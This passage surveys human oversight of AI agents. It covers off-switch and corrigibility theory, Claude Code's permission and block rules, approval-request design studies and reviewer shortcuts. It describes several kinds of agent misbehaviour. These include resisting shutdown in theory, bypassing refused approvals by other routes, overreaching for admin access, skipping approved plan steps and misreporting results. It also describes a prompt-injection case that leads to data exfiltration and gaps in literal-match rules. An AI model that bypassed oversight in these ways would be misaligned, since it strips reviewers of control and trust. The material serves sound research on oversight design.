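Several critics accept the mathematics but doubt that real agents would meet its conditions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives the example of an agent with a 10% chance of a sign error that turns a large penalty into a large reward. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the Off-Switch Game. It models an agent that learns what a person values by observing them.) In half of the cases with the error, it makes no difference. In the other half, or 5% of all cases, the agent ignores the shutdown command and causes a loss of 50. The average loss is therefore 2.5, which outweighs anything the person could gain from using the agent.

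If the designer instead hard-codes the agent to obey the command, the person can get a positive average of 0.9. But if a faulty agent can avoid the situation in which the command works, the average is negative again. Carey therefore proposes a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, and an agent with no incentive to remove or evade it. An approval step in the surrounding software is a simple version of such a module. Ensuring that the agent has no incentive to remove or evade it is harder, since the agent may reach the same result by a route that needs no approval.

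*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a little human error can remove the incentive to ask. In its example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and it believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5. If her answer misrepresents what she wants more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. The assistant might mishear her, or she might lie or be wrong about her preferences. In the folder example, however, with equal error rates in both directions, asking remains worthwhile until the reviewer is wrong 36% of the time, because there is much more harm to prevent.

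Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. An ideal agent never loses by hearing a free answer that it can ignore, but an agent that defers must follow the answer. Even the claim that free information never hurts depends on assumptions, such as the agent being certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and correct updating is computationally intractable in general.

One reply is that an agent shouldn't always obey a person who makes mistakes. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues showed that an agent acting on a fallible person's underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows instructions literally. Neth accepts that disobedience can be rational for an agent whose initial beliefs are reasonable. But the Off-Switch Game was attractive because designers would not have to get those beliefs exactly right, and they do have to when people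 can give misleading answers. In Neth's more serious example, an agent carries out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange, because it is confident that people would approve and thinks it might misread their answer.

The agent may also know things that the reviewer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with another file deletion. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the agent knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Code for version 2.0 crashes version 1.0, which is worth −5, while code for version 1.0 only fails on version 2.0, which is worth −1.

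If the agent always asks and the person sees only their own version number, their best average payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though both players are rational and share the same goal. If the agent could tell the person which code it had, always asking would yield 2, so showing the person more would fix the problem in this case. Garber and colleagues warn that partial remedies can backfire, because in some games giving the person more information, or letting the two communicate a little, makes the agent defer less often. They assume throughout that there is no penalty for asking.

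That assumption matters in ordinary use. The post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless. ("Corrigible" describes an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down.) The post also considers an agent that works for 100 rounds. If told to shut off after its first proposal, this agent does better by staying on and proposing something else. The post suggests adding a third answer, "wait", which refuses the action without ending the run. Many approval steps already work this way, but the reviewer then needs a separate way to stop the agent altogether.

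Imperfect deference might still prevent the worst outcomes, according to the same post. In its examples, agents that broke the strict definition usually paused or looked for more information, and they were unlikely to carry out the action the person had just refused.

A more basic objection, made in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that an agent uncertain about human values could avoid being shut down, study people until it had learned all it could, and then act on its conclusions. It would then have no more reason to defer, and an agent that expected this might resist shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since in their model the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about *U*.

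If the agent ends up with the right values, its no longer deferring to people may not matter much. The post *Updated deference is not a strong argument* disputes that this problem weighs heavily against designing agents to be uncertain. A comment on the post explains that others remain worried because they want shutdown to protect people when the learning process reaches the wrong answer, and uncertainty that disappears with more evidence cannot do that.

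Most of these objections are somewhat weaker when software enforces the approval step, because the agent does not choose whether to ask. The objections about the reviewer's errors and ignorance still fully apply.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati extend the Off-Switch Game from one decision to a long series of decisions. At each step, an existing model, which they leave unchanged, proposes an action, and a separate layer decides whether the agent will "play" or "ask". The person chooses "trust" or "oversee", and their review affects the outcome only when the agent asks and the person oversees. The Off-Switch Game is the special case with one decision and a person who always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the agent down.

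The paper's first theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy is safe for the person. If the agent benefits by switching from "ask" to "play" in one situation, the person cannot be worse off, provided two assumptions hold. First, the game must be a "Markov potential game", meaning that when one player alone changes behaviour, a single shared quantity, Φ, changes by exactly as much as that player's own value. Second, being asked must not in itself benefit the person; this is called the "ask-burden" assumption.

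In the proof, the agent's value is Φ plus a term that the agent cannot affect, so if it gains by playing, Φ must have risen or stayed the same. The person's value is Φ plus a term that depends on the agent's behaviour. By the second assumption, that term does not fall when the agent stops asking, so the person's value cannot fall either.

The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the person identical rewards, but the theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other by definition. The paper also proves a weaker result for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward departs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. In one of the paper's experiments, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to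 200, equivalent to four safety violations with a penalty of 50 each.

The second theorem assumes a shared reward with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. It also assumes at least one pair of strategies is completely safe. Among the safe pairs, the one with the lowest oversight penalty is stable, meaning that neither player can lower that penalty alone without giving up safety. Much of this follows from the definitions. The practical work is in meeting the assumptions, since somebody must specify which actions are unsafe in every situation, and the person's corrections must be good enough to make complete safety possible.

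### Testing the Oversight Game

The first experiment used a 10 × 12 grid called Lavaland. The researchers trained an agent to reach a goal by the shortest paths, then placed lava in three spots along its route. The simulated person could recognise danger but did not know the way, so a correction was a random safe move. The penalty was 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Over 5,000 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent's rate of asking and the person's rate of overseeing each fell from about half the time to 28.2%. When the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking, the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the person oversaw about 32%, still without violations.

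The second experiment was closer to office work. Overman and Bayati took 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of risky tasks for AI assistants, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn them into short sequences of decisions. Language models with 30.5 billion parameters played both the agent and a simulated human. The researchers trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Across ten training runs, the agent asked at about 99% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, while the simulated human oversaw at about 99% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The average test score rose from about −20 to +8.4.

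In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock, based on an invitation email. Acting alone, the assistant has an 80% chance of admitting the wrong people and a 75% chance of setting the wrong duration. Each error subtracts 40 points from the score, and asking and overseeing subtract 3 each. Asking only about the guests and the duration scores about +21, compared with −32 for never asking and about −18 for always asking.

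The simulated overseer, however, prevents every violation it reviews. Asking at the guest-list step therefore prevents an expected loss of 32 and adds a loss of 6. With a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of violations, asking would prevent a loss of just 4.4, less than it adds, and the same is true at the second step. The break-even catch rates for the two steps are about 19% and 20%. The steps in the scenarios also carry either no risk or a large one, and their descriptions often make clear what information is missing, as in "no end time". Deciding when to ask is much harder for an agent that must judge whether a particular command carries a 1% or a 10% risk.

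Both theorems leave out the case in which the agent should ask but doesn't. Once it chooses "play", the person cannot override it. The guarantees also apply only to agents that meet their assumptions. Overman and Bayati treat these assumptions as specifications, so a designer must build the rewards to fit them and then train the agent to follow those rewards. Even a well-trained agent can ask only when it recognises a risk. An agent that mistook someone else's job for its user's would consider cancelling that job safe.

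## Sorting actions into allowed, asked about and forbidden

Many systems use rules outside the agent instead of relying on the agent to recognise a risky action. The rules let a proposed action run, hold it until a person approves or rejects it, or block it. They are based on features that are easier to check than the chance of harm, such as whether the action changes anything and where it takes effect.

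### Claude Code's order of decision

Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic publishes the tool's rules in detail. In automatic mode, each proposed action goes through a fixed sequence of steps, and the first step that applies determines how the action is handled.

1. **Rules written by the user or the organisation.** An allow rule lets a matching command run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule stops the agent until a person approves. Claude Code itself enforces these rules, as Anthropic points out.
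2. **Actions that cannot change anything, and edits inside the project.** Searching text, opening files and editing the project's own files need no approval.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to an automated check, an AI model that approves or blocks them in place of a person.

The second step saves a lot of time, but it relies on two assumptions that don't always hold. Although reading a file changes nothing, an agent may read a password that it later sends to someone, or a page containing planted instructions. Claude Code therefore asks the user the first time the agent's file tools read something outside the project, and the user can block all such reads from then on.

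The other assumption is that someone can inspect an edit later and undo it. That fails for files that tell other programs what to run. If an agent changed the file that lists the commands to run before each commit (a saved set of changes), the new commands could run before anyone looked at the edit. Claude Code keeps a list of protected files that includes these and the agent's own permission settings. In automatic mode, it sends any change to a protected file to the automated check, even if the user has written a rule that allows the change.

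No allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the root of the file system. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to respond to the approval prompt before Claude Code refuses the command.

### Block rules and exceptions

The automated check uses written rules. In March 2026 Anthropic described more than twenty default block rules in four groups. The November documentation has a longer, ungrouped list, but many of the newer rules fit into the original four groups.

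| Group | Examples from March 2026 | Example from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying data or sending it out | Overwriting a project's shared history (a "force push"); mass deletion in cloud storage | Deleting a folder when the check cannot tell which folder the command refers to |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging; changing the agent's own permissions | Removing a test that guards access control |
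| Crossing a trust boundary | Running code from an outside project; searching stored credentials for one that works | Redirecting a service's address to an unrelated third party |
| Bypassing review or affecting others | Releasing software to customers; changing jobs the agent did not create | Merging a change that no person has approved |

The check is supposed to judge what an action does, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check evaluates the script's contents. If the agent chains several commands, the check treats them as one action. This helps catch harmful actions split into harmless-looking steps, but only when the check can connect the steps.

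Exceptions allow harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise stop. The default exceptions are narrow. For example, an agent may install a software package that the project's files already list, because somebody has already chosen it. It may also delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, because this doesn't affect anyone else's work.

Many of the rules also depend on what counts as "outside". By default, Claude Code trusts only the project folder and the online copies of the project that the user had already set up when the session began. An organisation can add its own servers and storage by describing them in ordinary language. Anthropic's reason is that the same upload may be routine if it goes to a team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one.

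Rule sets also change. In March the check blocked the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone works from. By November it allowed this by default, while still blocking force pushes and uploads containing secrets. An organisation that wants a person to see every upload now has to add an ask rule, and such rules match commands literally. Anthropic warns that a rule matching commands that begin with "git push" misses the same operation written as "git -C", a folder name and then "push". Using a model alongside fixed rules covers some of the gaps, because a rule always stops the wording it matches and a model can recognise wordings the rule misses, though it sometimes misclassifies them.

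### What the user can override

In August 2026 Anthropic described a category called "hard denies", which the check is designed never to approve. The built-in rule covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside address. Anyone who really wants to do this must leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. The order within the check is now:

1. Hard denies block the action, whatever the user has said.
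2. Soft denies, which cover most destructive actions, block it provisionally.
3. Exceptions lift a soft deny that they match.
4. A clear and specific request from the user lifts any remaining soft deny.

Even a hard deny depends on a model recognising that the action fits the description. A developer's own exception can also override a soft deny written by their employer. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic tells organisations to write a deny rule in centrally managed settings, because Claude Code applies it before the model's check and developers cannot override it.

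### "Clean up old branches"

In one incident in Anthropic's log, an agent was asked to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project that may exist on one person's computer, on the shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them.

Suppose the same thing happened under the current rules, and the user had written no rule about branches. Listing the branches would run because it only reads information. The deletion is neither a read nor an edit to a project file, so it would go to the automated check. There it would match a soft deny because it would destroy work on a shared server. The agent hadn't created the branches, so only the user's request could lift the block.

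The request is too vague to authorise the agent's action. "Old" might mean already merged, untouched for a year, or belonging to someone who has left. The user might also have meant only the copies on their own computer. Under Anthropic's rule, the user must have authorised the action itself, and a connection with the user's goal is not enough. Everything the agent chose for itself, including the server, the pattern and the list of branches, counts as unauthorised until the user confirms it.

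The agent should take the few seconds needed to ask, since a wrong guess could delete a colleague's unfinished work. It can show the user its list of branches to delete and wait for an answer. A reply such as "delete login-test and old-header from the server" names both the action and its targets, so it should lift the block. "You can delete branches" should not, because Anthropic requires approval to include the specifics that make an action dangerous as well as the action itself. Approval covers only the named deletion unless the user says otherwise.

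Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the check blocks uploads that it would normally allow, and the agent cannot lift the ban by deciding that some condition has been met. But the check rereads the conversation each time, so the ban, unlike a deny rule, may disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but counted a loosely related remark as consent. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change), and the check treated this as permission for a force push.

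### Asking by function, risk or past choices

Amazon Web Services sorts actions by function in Bedrock Agents, its service for building business agents. Amazon's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an assistant that handles requests for time off. The assistant can look up an employee's remaining days off without approval. Booking, changing or cancelling leave alters a database, so the developer requires a person to approve it.

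With "user confirmation", the employee sees the proposed function and its details, such as three days of leave from a certain date, and confirms or rejects the request. With "return of control", the agent prepares the request but never carries it out. The application shows the employee an editable form and submits the final version itself. In the example, the employee notices that the leave starts on a Sunday and corrects the date. With user confirmation, they would have had to reject the request and explain the mistake to the agent.

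Editing creates a new risk because the agent checked the request before the employee edited it. If the agent confirmed that three days fit within a balance of five and the employee then changed the number to 100, the application would have to catch the error. Return of control also takes more work to build. AWS closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, but the two patterns do not depend on the service.

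Sorting by function is simpler than Claude Code's method and does not require a model to interpret what the user meant. It works when an agent has a dozen functions that each do one thing. But a coding agent's most important function is "run a shell command", which can list a folder or erase a disk. With a single rule for that function, users would either have to approve commands constantly or the agent could run nearly anything without approval.

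AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends sorting any agent's actions into tiers by risk. Read-only operations run without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people. If nobody answers in time, the usual default is to block the action. Reviewers may approve a recurring operation in advance, but only for a specific command or resource, not for a whole type of operation.

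AWS and Anthropic disagree about whether fixed rules or a model should sort actions. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision, because text planted in a document could lead a model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. A model may assess the risk, but the fixed rules then check its assessment. Anthropic lets a model decide but doesn't show it most of what the agent has read, including web pages and command output. AWS's approach seems safer where the operations are few and known in advance. It is harder to apply to shell commands, since nobody can write a fixed rule for every script an agent might produce.

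In its response to a US government consultation on agent security, Microsoft proposed sending reviewers only those actions that have a high impact or that the system is uncertain about. The two conditions catch different errors. An agent unsure which of two customers to refund should ask, even if the sum is small. But if the agent confidently picks the wrong customer, only the impact condition can catch the mistake. It is therefore risky to let a high-impact action skip review because the agent is confident.

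### Predicting the user's answer

Another way to ask less often is to predict what the user would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this for sharing personal data with outside tools in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 203 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each kind of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task did not need.

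The predictor combined a language model with a system similar to those that recommend films. The language model received the participant's age range, education, gender, attitudes to privacy and earlier choices. The second system added confident predictions based on people who had made similar choices. Wu and colleagues trained the predictor on some questions and tested it on others, using 7,563 decisions from 181 participants.

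The predictor got 85.1% of the decisions right. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, which would leave people to answer the other three-quarters. It would have granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused, or about 350 unwanted disclosures. With no record of a person's earlier choices, accuracy was only 66.9%. Participants had granted 69% of these requests, so a program that granted every request would have been right slightly more often, though it would also have granted all the ones that people refused. Choices from one to four earlier questions raised the predictor's accuracy to 77.7%.

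The test also left out many of the difficult cases. Wu and colleagues used only "always" and "never" answers, but participants chose one of those less than half the time for data that the tasks did need. Otherwise, they wanted the assistant to ask again. The test therefore can't show whether the predictor can identify when someone would want to be asked.

Past choices may also be poor ones, and a system that copies them will copy any mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and only 3% of participants never shared more than was necessary. Copying may be tolerable for film preferences, on which people mostly agreed, but it is a bad basis for approving deletions or payments. The study did not test such actions, and a user who has approved a hundred harmless commands has revealed little about whether they would approve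 a destructive one.

### Limits that need no reviewer

Several limits on an agent work without asking a person for approval. They are usually better than an approval step when the task doesn't need a dangerous ability.

**Narrow credentials** restrict what an agent can do once it has logged in. If the agent cleaning up branches had a login that could delete only branches it had created, the server would refuse every other deletion, however the agent worded the command. At Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it, but the check would have been unnecessary if Claude's login could not grant administrative roles. Narrow credentials work best when the owner knows beforehand what the task requires. If the agent keeps needing more access, somebody will probably replace the narrow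 login with a broad one.

**Isolated environments** confine a program to certain files and network addresses. They work better than approval for unfamiliar code, because the owner can limit the damage without having to understand a three-hundred-line script. Isolation must cover both files and the network, since an agent that can read a secret and reach the internet can send the secret out. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but laborious, because each new ability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An isolated agent can still delete the project it is working on, so the owner needs another copy.

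**Spending caps** suit costs that build up through many small purchases, each of which a reviewer might reasonably approve. The bank or cloud company has to enforce the cap, and the agent must not be able to raise it. A cap does not stop a fraudulent invoice that falls under the limit, so invoices still need a reviewer.

Reversible operations reduce the loss from a mistake. A "delete" command might move files to a holding folder for 30 days, so the agent can work without waiting for approval and the owner can restore anything it should have kept. This is better than requiring approval if someone is likely to notice the error within 30 days and the agent has no permission to empty the folder. It cannot help if the agent leaks a password.

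Human approval is better than other limits when the task requires the dangerous ability and the right decision depends on something only a person knows. For example, an agent that releases software needs credentials to do so, but those credentials cannot be set to allow a version that is ready and block one that the sales team has asked to delay. The other limits can keep such cases few enough for a reviewer to have time to consider them.

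### Disagreement about what is risky

All these designs depend on someone being able to tell which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) examined how far reviewers might agree, using 125 actions that a coding agent could propose. He labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The set was deliberately difficult, with 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package or releasing software to a test site, 23 disguised or hostile ones, and 16 that looked alarming but were mostly harmless.

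Turan then had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. He measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of reviewer pairs that agree, averaged over the actions, and *P*ₑ is the share expected if reviewers assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three personas scored 0.52, conventionally called moderate agreement. If they had used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 33%, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean pairs agreed about 68% of the time.

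Most of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so the pragmatic persona would have let at least 42 actions run that the cautious one would have stopped. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well (0.71 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters), while the pragmatic persona agreed less with each of them (0.42 and 0.47).

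These figures do not show how much human reviewers would disagree. A model told to be cautious will label more actions risky than one told to be pragmatic, so the figures partly reflect the instructions. Real colleagues might agree more because they share training and know the same systems, or less because they notice different things. The actions were also chosen for their difficulty, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher. The reference labels are one person's judgement, and the label chosen by most personas matched them only 74% of the time. Turan acknowledges that the personas are a substitute for people and that the set is small.

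The finding is still a reason not to treat one person's labels as the truth when testing a rule set. Turan limits the point to judgements that stay subjective or whose results take a long time to appear. In bank fraud, investigators can eventually establish what happened and compare each decision with it. For an agent's actions, an organisation could have several of its reviewers label a sample separately and then discuss the cases where they disagree.

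Some disagreements will arise because the description of an action leaves out relevant facts. "Install a package" could mean installing one that the project already lists or installing a new one. Claude Code's exception allows the agent to do the first but sends the second to the check. Reviewers with different attitudes to risk could probably agree on the first, leaving only the second to discuss.

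## Deciding what the reviewer sees

When a rule sends an action to a person for approval, the reviewer can judge only what the request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which approval requests showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

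### What a request should contain

An approval request should show the exact action, with the real file names, recipients and amounts. These details should come from the software that will carry out the action, since an agent's summary ("send the report") may omit the detail that matters. The software should run exactly what the reviewer approved, and require new approval if anything changes.

The reviewer also needs to know what the action affects. The command "git reset --hard" discards uncommitted changes, so it can destroy a day's work in one project and do nothing in a project that has no such changes. Anthropic now provides the state of the project to Claude Code's automated check before commands like this one, and a human reviewer needs the same information.

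A decision deserves more care when no one can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that requests state whether an action can be rolled back and how. "Last night's backup has these files" is more useful than "reversible", because the reviewer can check it.

The reviewer should also see the user's original request. In the survey, 67% of those asked about permissions said they were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task. If the request isn't shown, the reviewer has to judge the fit from memory, even though they may have set the task hours ago or somebody else may have set it.

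Finally, some of the evidence should come from a source other than the agent. An agent that has mistaken a colleague's job for its user's will describe it as "your job". The reviewer could catch the mistake by checking the cluster's record of who started the job.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such information helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files and approved the recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

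Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
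| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two designs contained identical facts, and the adjusted difference between them, 7.9 percentage points, is uncertain (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Neither design worked well when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, and each let through 7 of 30 such requests.

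Volunteers took about 17 seconds longer per request with the fullest design than with the short description, or about 28 minutes over 100 requests. The fullest design therefore makes more sense for a few consequential actions than for every command. Reviewers at work would see harmful requests far less often than these volunteers did, and might be less alert to them.

The facts in the last design came from software that records what the agent does and which files it used to make others. In a separate test, this software correctly flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge six. It detected 86% of the harmful actions that involved earlier steps, but only 38% without the user's own instructions and 64% when the record had gaps. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study does not show whether people would notice a wrong one.

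A well-designed request is useless if it never appears. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions by itself under a setting called "Needs approval", in one case creating an email draft without asking. Anyone relying on such a setting should first try some harmless actions to check whether the requests appear.

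### Approving a plan or a single action

Claude Code can write a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for individual permissions, and it takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, because a plan is written in ordinary language and the user sees it before turning to something else.

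The figures alone cannot establish it, though, because a plan contains many decisions. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each decision, they would reject about 39% of plans containing 16 decisions without being any more careful. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which has little to do with safety. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a low rejection rate for them could be correct. Anthropic's separate test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence that people miss such commands. No comparable test shows how many dangerous plans people catch.

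The two kinds of approval also catch different mistakes. A plan lets the reviewer see whether the agent has misunderstood the goal or combined steps in a risky way. But "remove unused accounts" may be a sensible line in a plan even if the agent later selects the wrong accounts. Only a request made after the agent has selected them can include the actual list.

An agent may also depart from the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent across four language models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Nothing enforced this plan, and the agent skipped, reordered and added steps. With GPT-5 mini, for example, it usually did not reproduce the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations. No user had approved these plans, which came from the agent's standing instructions,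 and the models are now old, so the exact violation rates may not apply to current products.

Written project rules have a similar weakness. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against changes coding agents made to public projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents tended to follow an instruction either always or never. A team could therefore find out which of its rules its agent ignores and enforce those in software.

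Some departures from the plan are sensible, for instance when a file it names doesn't exist. They become a problem when the person who approved the plan doesn't know about them. If the plan lists the files the agent will change and the servers it will contact, the software can turn that list into permissions for the run and ask for approval again when the agent needs something else. This works less well for steps such as "test the fix thoroughly", which no permission can enforce.

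Refusals can be ambiguous as well. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but continued the work another way, and he could not tell whether this went against his refusals. A person who refuses access to a password file might want to protect only that file, or might want the agent to do nothing that requires the password. The approval request should let the person specify which they mean.

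### Shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly for professional work, most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at the same large technology company. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers assigned it small tasks that finished quickly.

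The code was hard for the developers to review because they had not written it. They also had to reread it after every correction, in case the agent had changed something else. They coped by taking four shortcuts.

The first was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. One developer read only the plan and the outcome, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." This is risky because agents sometimes depart from their plans, as Liu and colleagues recorded.

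Another approach was to accept passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. But tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Code that passes every test for calculating an invoice can also send a copy of the invoice to a stranger.

Developers also skimmed, glancing at file names, summaries and sometimes diagrams they had asked the agent to draw, and expected any serious problem to stand out.

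When they did not know a subject, they tended to trust the agent, even though they were then least able to spot its mistakes. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the agents agreed. But two agents can make the same mistake, particularly if they read the same misleading document.

The agent writes the plan and the summary, and often the tests too. If it has misunderstood the task, all three may agree and still be wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations when there is more work than anyone can check in full. Their interviews show that experienced people use them, but don't measure how many errors get through as a result.

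### Records of an agent's work

A better record might reduce the need for such shortcuts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and records each step in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the existing record and found it long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. It did this in six attempts, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

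The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 390 seconds |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 390 seconds |
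| Specification | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each design was tested with different questions, so some of the difference between designs may reflect how hard the questions were. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible series of steps even when the agent carried one of them out badly.

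In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record and compared this design with the original display. Twelve new participants had about five minutes to judge each answer, and half the answers were wrong. Correct judgements rose only from 35 of 48 to 37 of 48. The average time to identify a wrong answer fell from 271 seconds to 230, although with so few people this could be chance. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old one.

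The extra confidence may have come from the ticks beside the requirements. The researchers prepared the specification from the agent's account, so a requirement still got a green tick when the agent wrongly reported it as met. A safer version would reserve ticks for facts that other software has checked. The list of assumptions seems worth keeping, since participants valued it and it can reveal choices the user never made. In the aquarium task, for instance, the agent assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

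### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Sometimes the page an agent is working on is designed to mislead. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied 16 "dark patterns", designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to allow data sharing. Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, doing eight others. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

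Participants avoided ten of the 16 designs more often when watching the agent than when working alone. The rate was unchanged for four designs and fell for two. The paper says that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but this includes the four ties. Averaged across the designs, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. The largest increase, from 33% to 80%, was for settings already selected for the user. Participants often succeeded by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, without recognising the manipulation.

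Oversight did not help when a page made registration look compulsory. Only 25% of participants avoided that design while watching the agent, compared with 40% when working alone. When a page disguised important information, avoidance rose from 20% alone to 33% with the agent, but most people still missed it. In an earlier phase, Operator worked alone, avoiding 11 of the designs and stopping to ask its user about the other five. People avoided those five least often, both when watching the agent and when working by themselves. The agent was therefore asking at the right moments, but giving the decision to someone likely to miss the same trick. A request that quoted the disguised term might have helped more than another pause.

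Participants watching the agent said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Watching also took mental effort. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. These accounts of effort come from interviews. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so the smaller changes could reflect one or two people.

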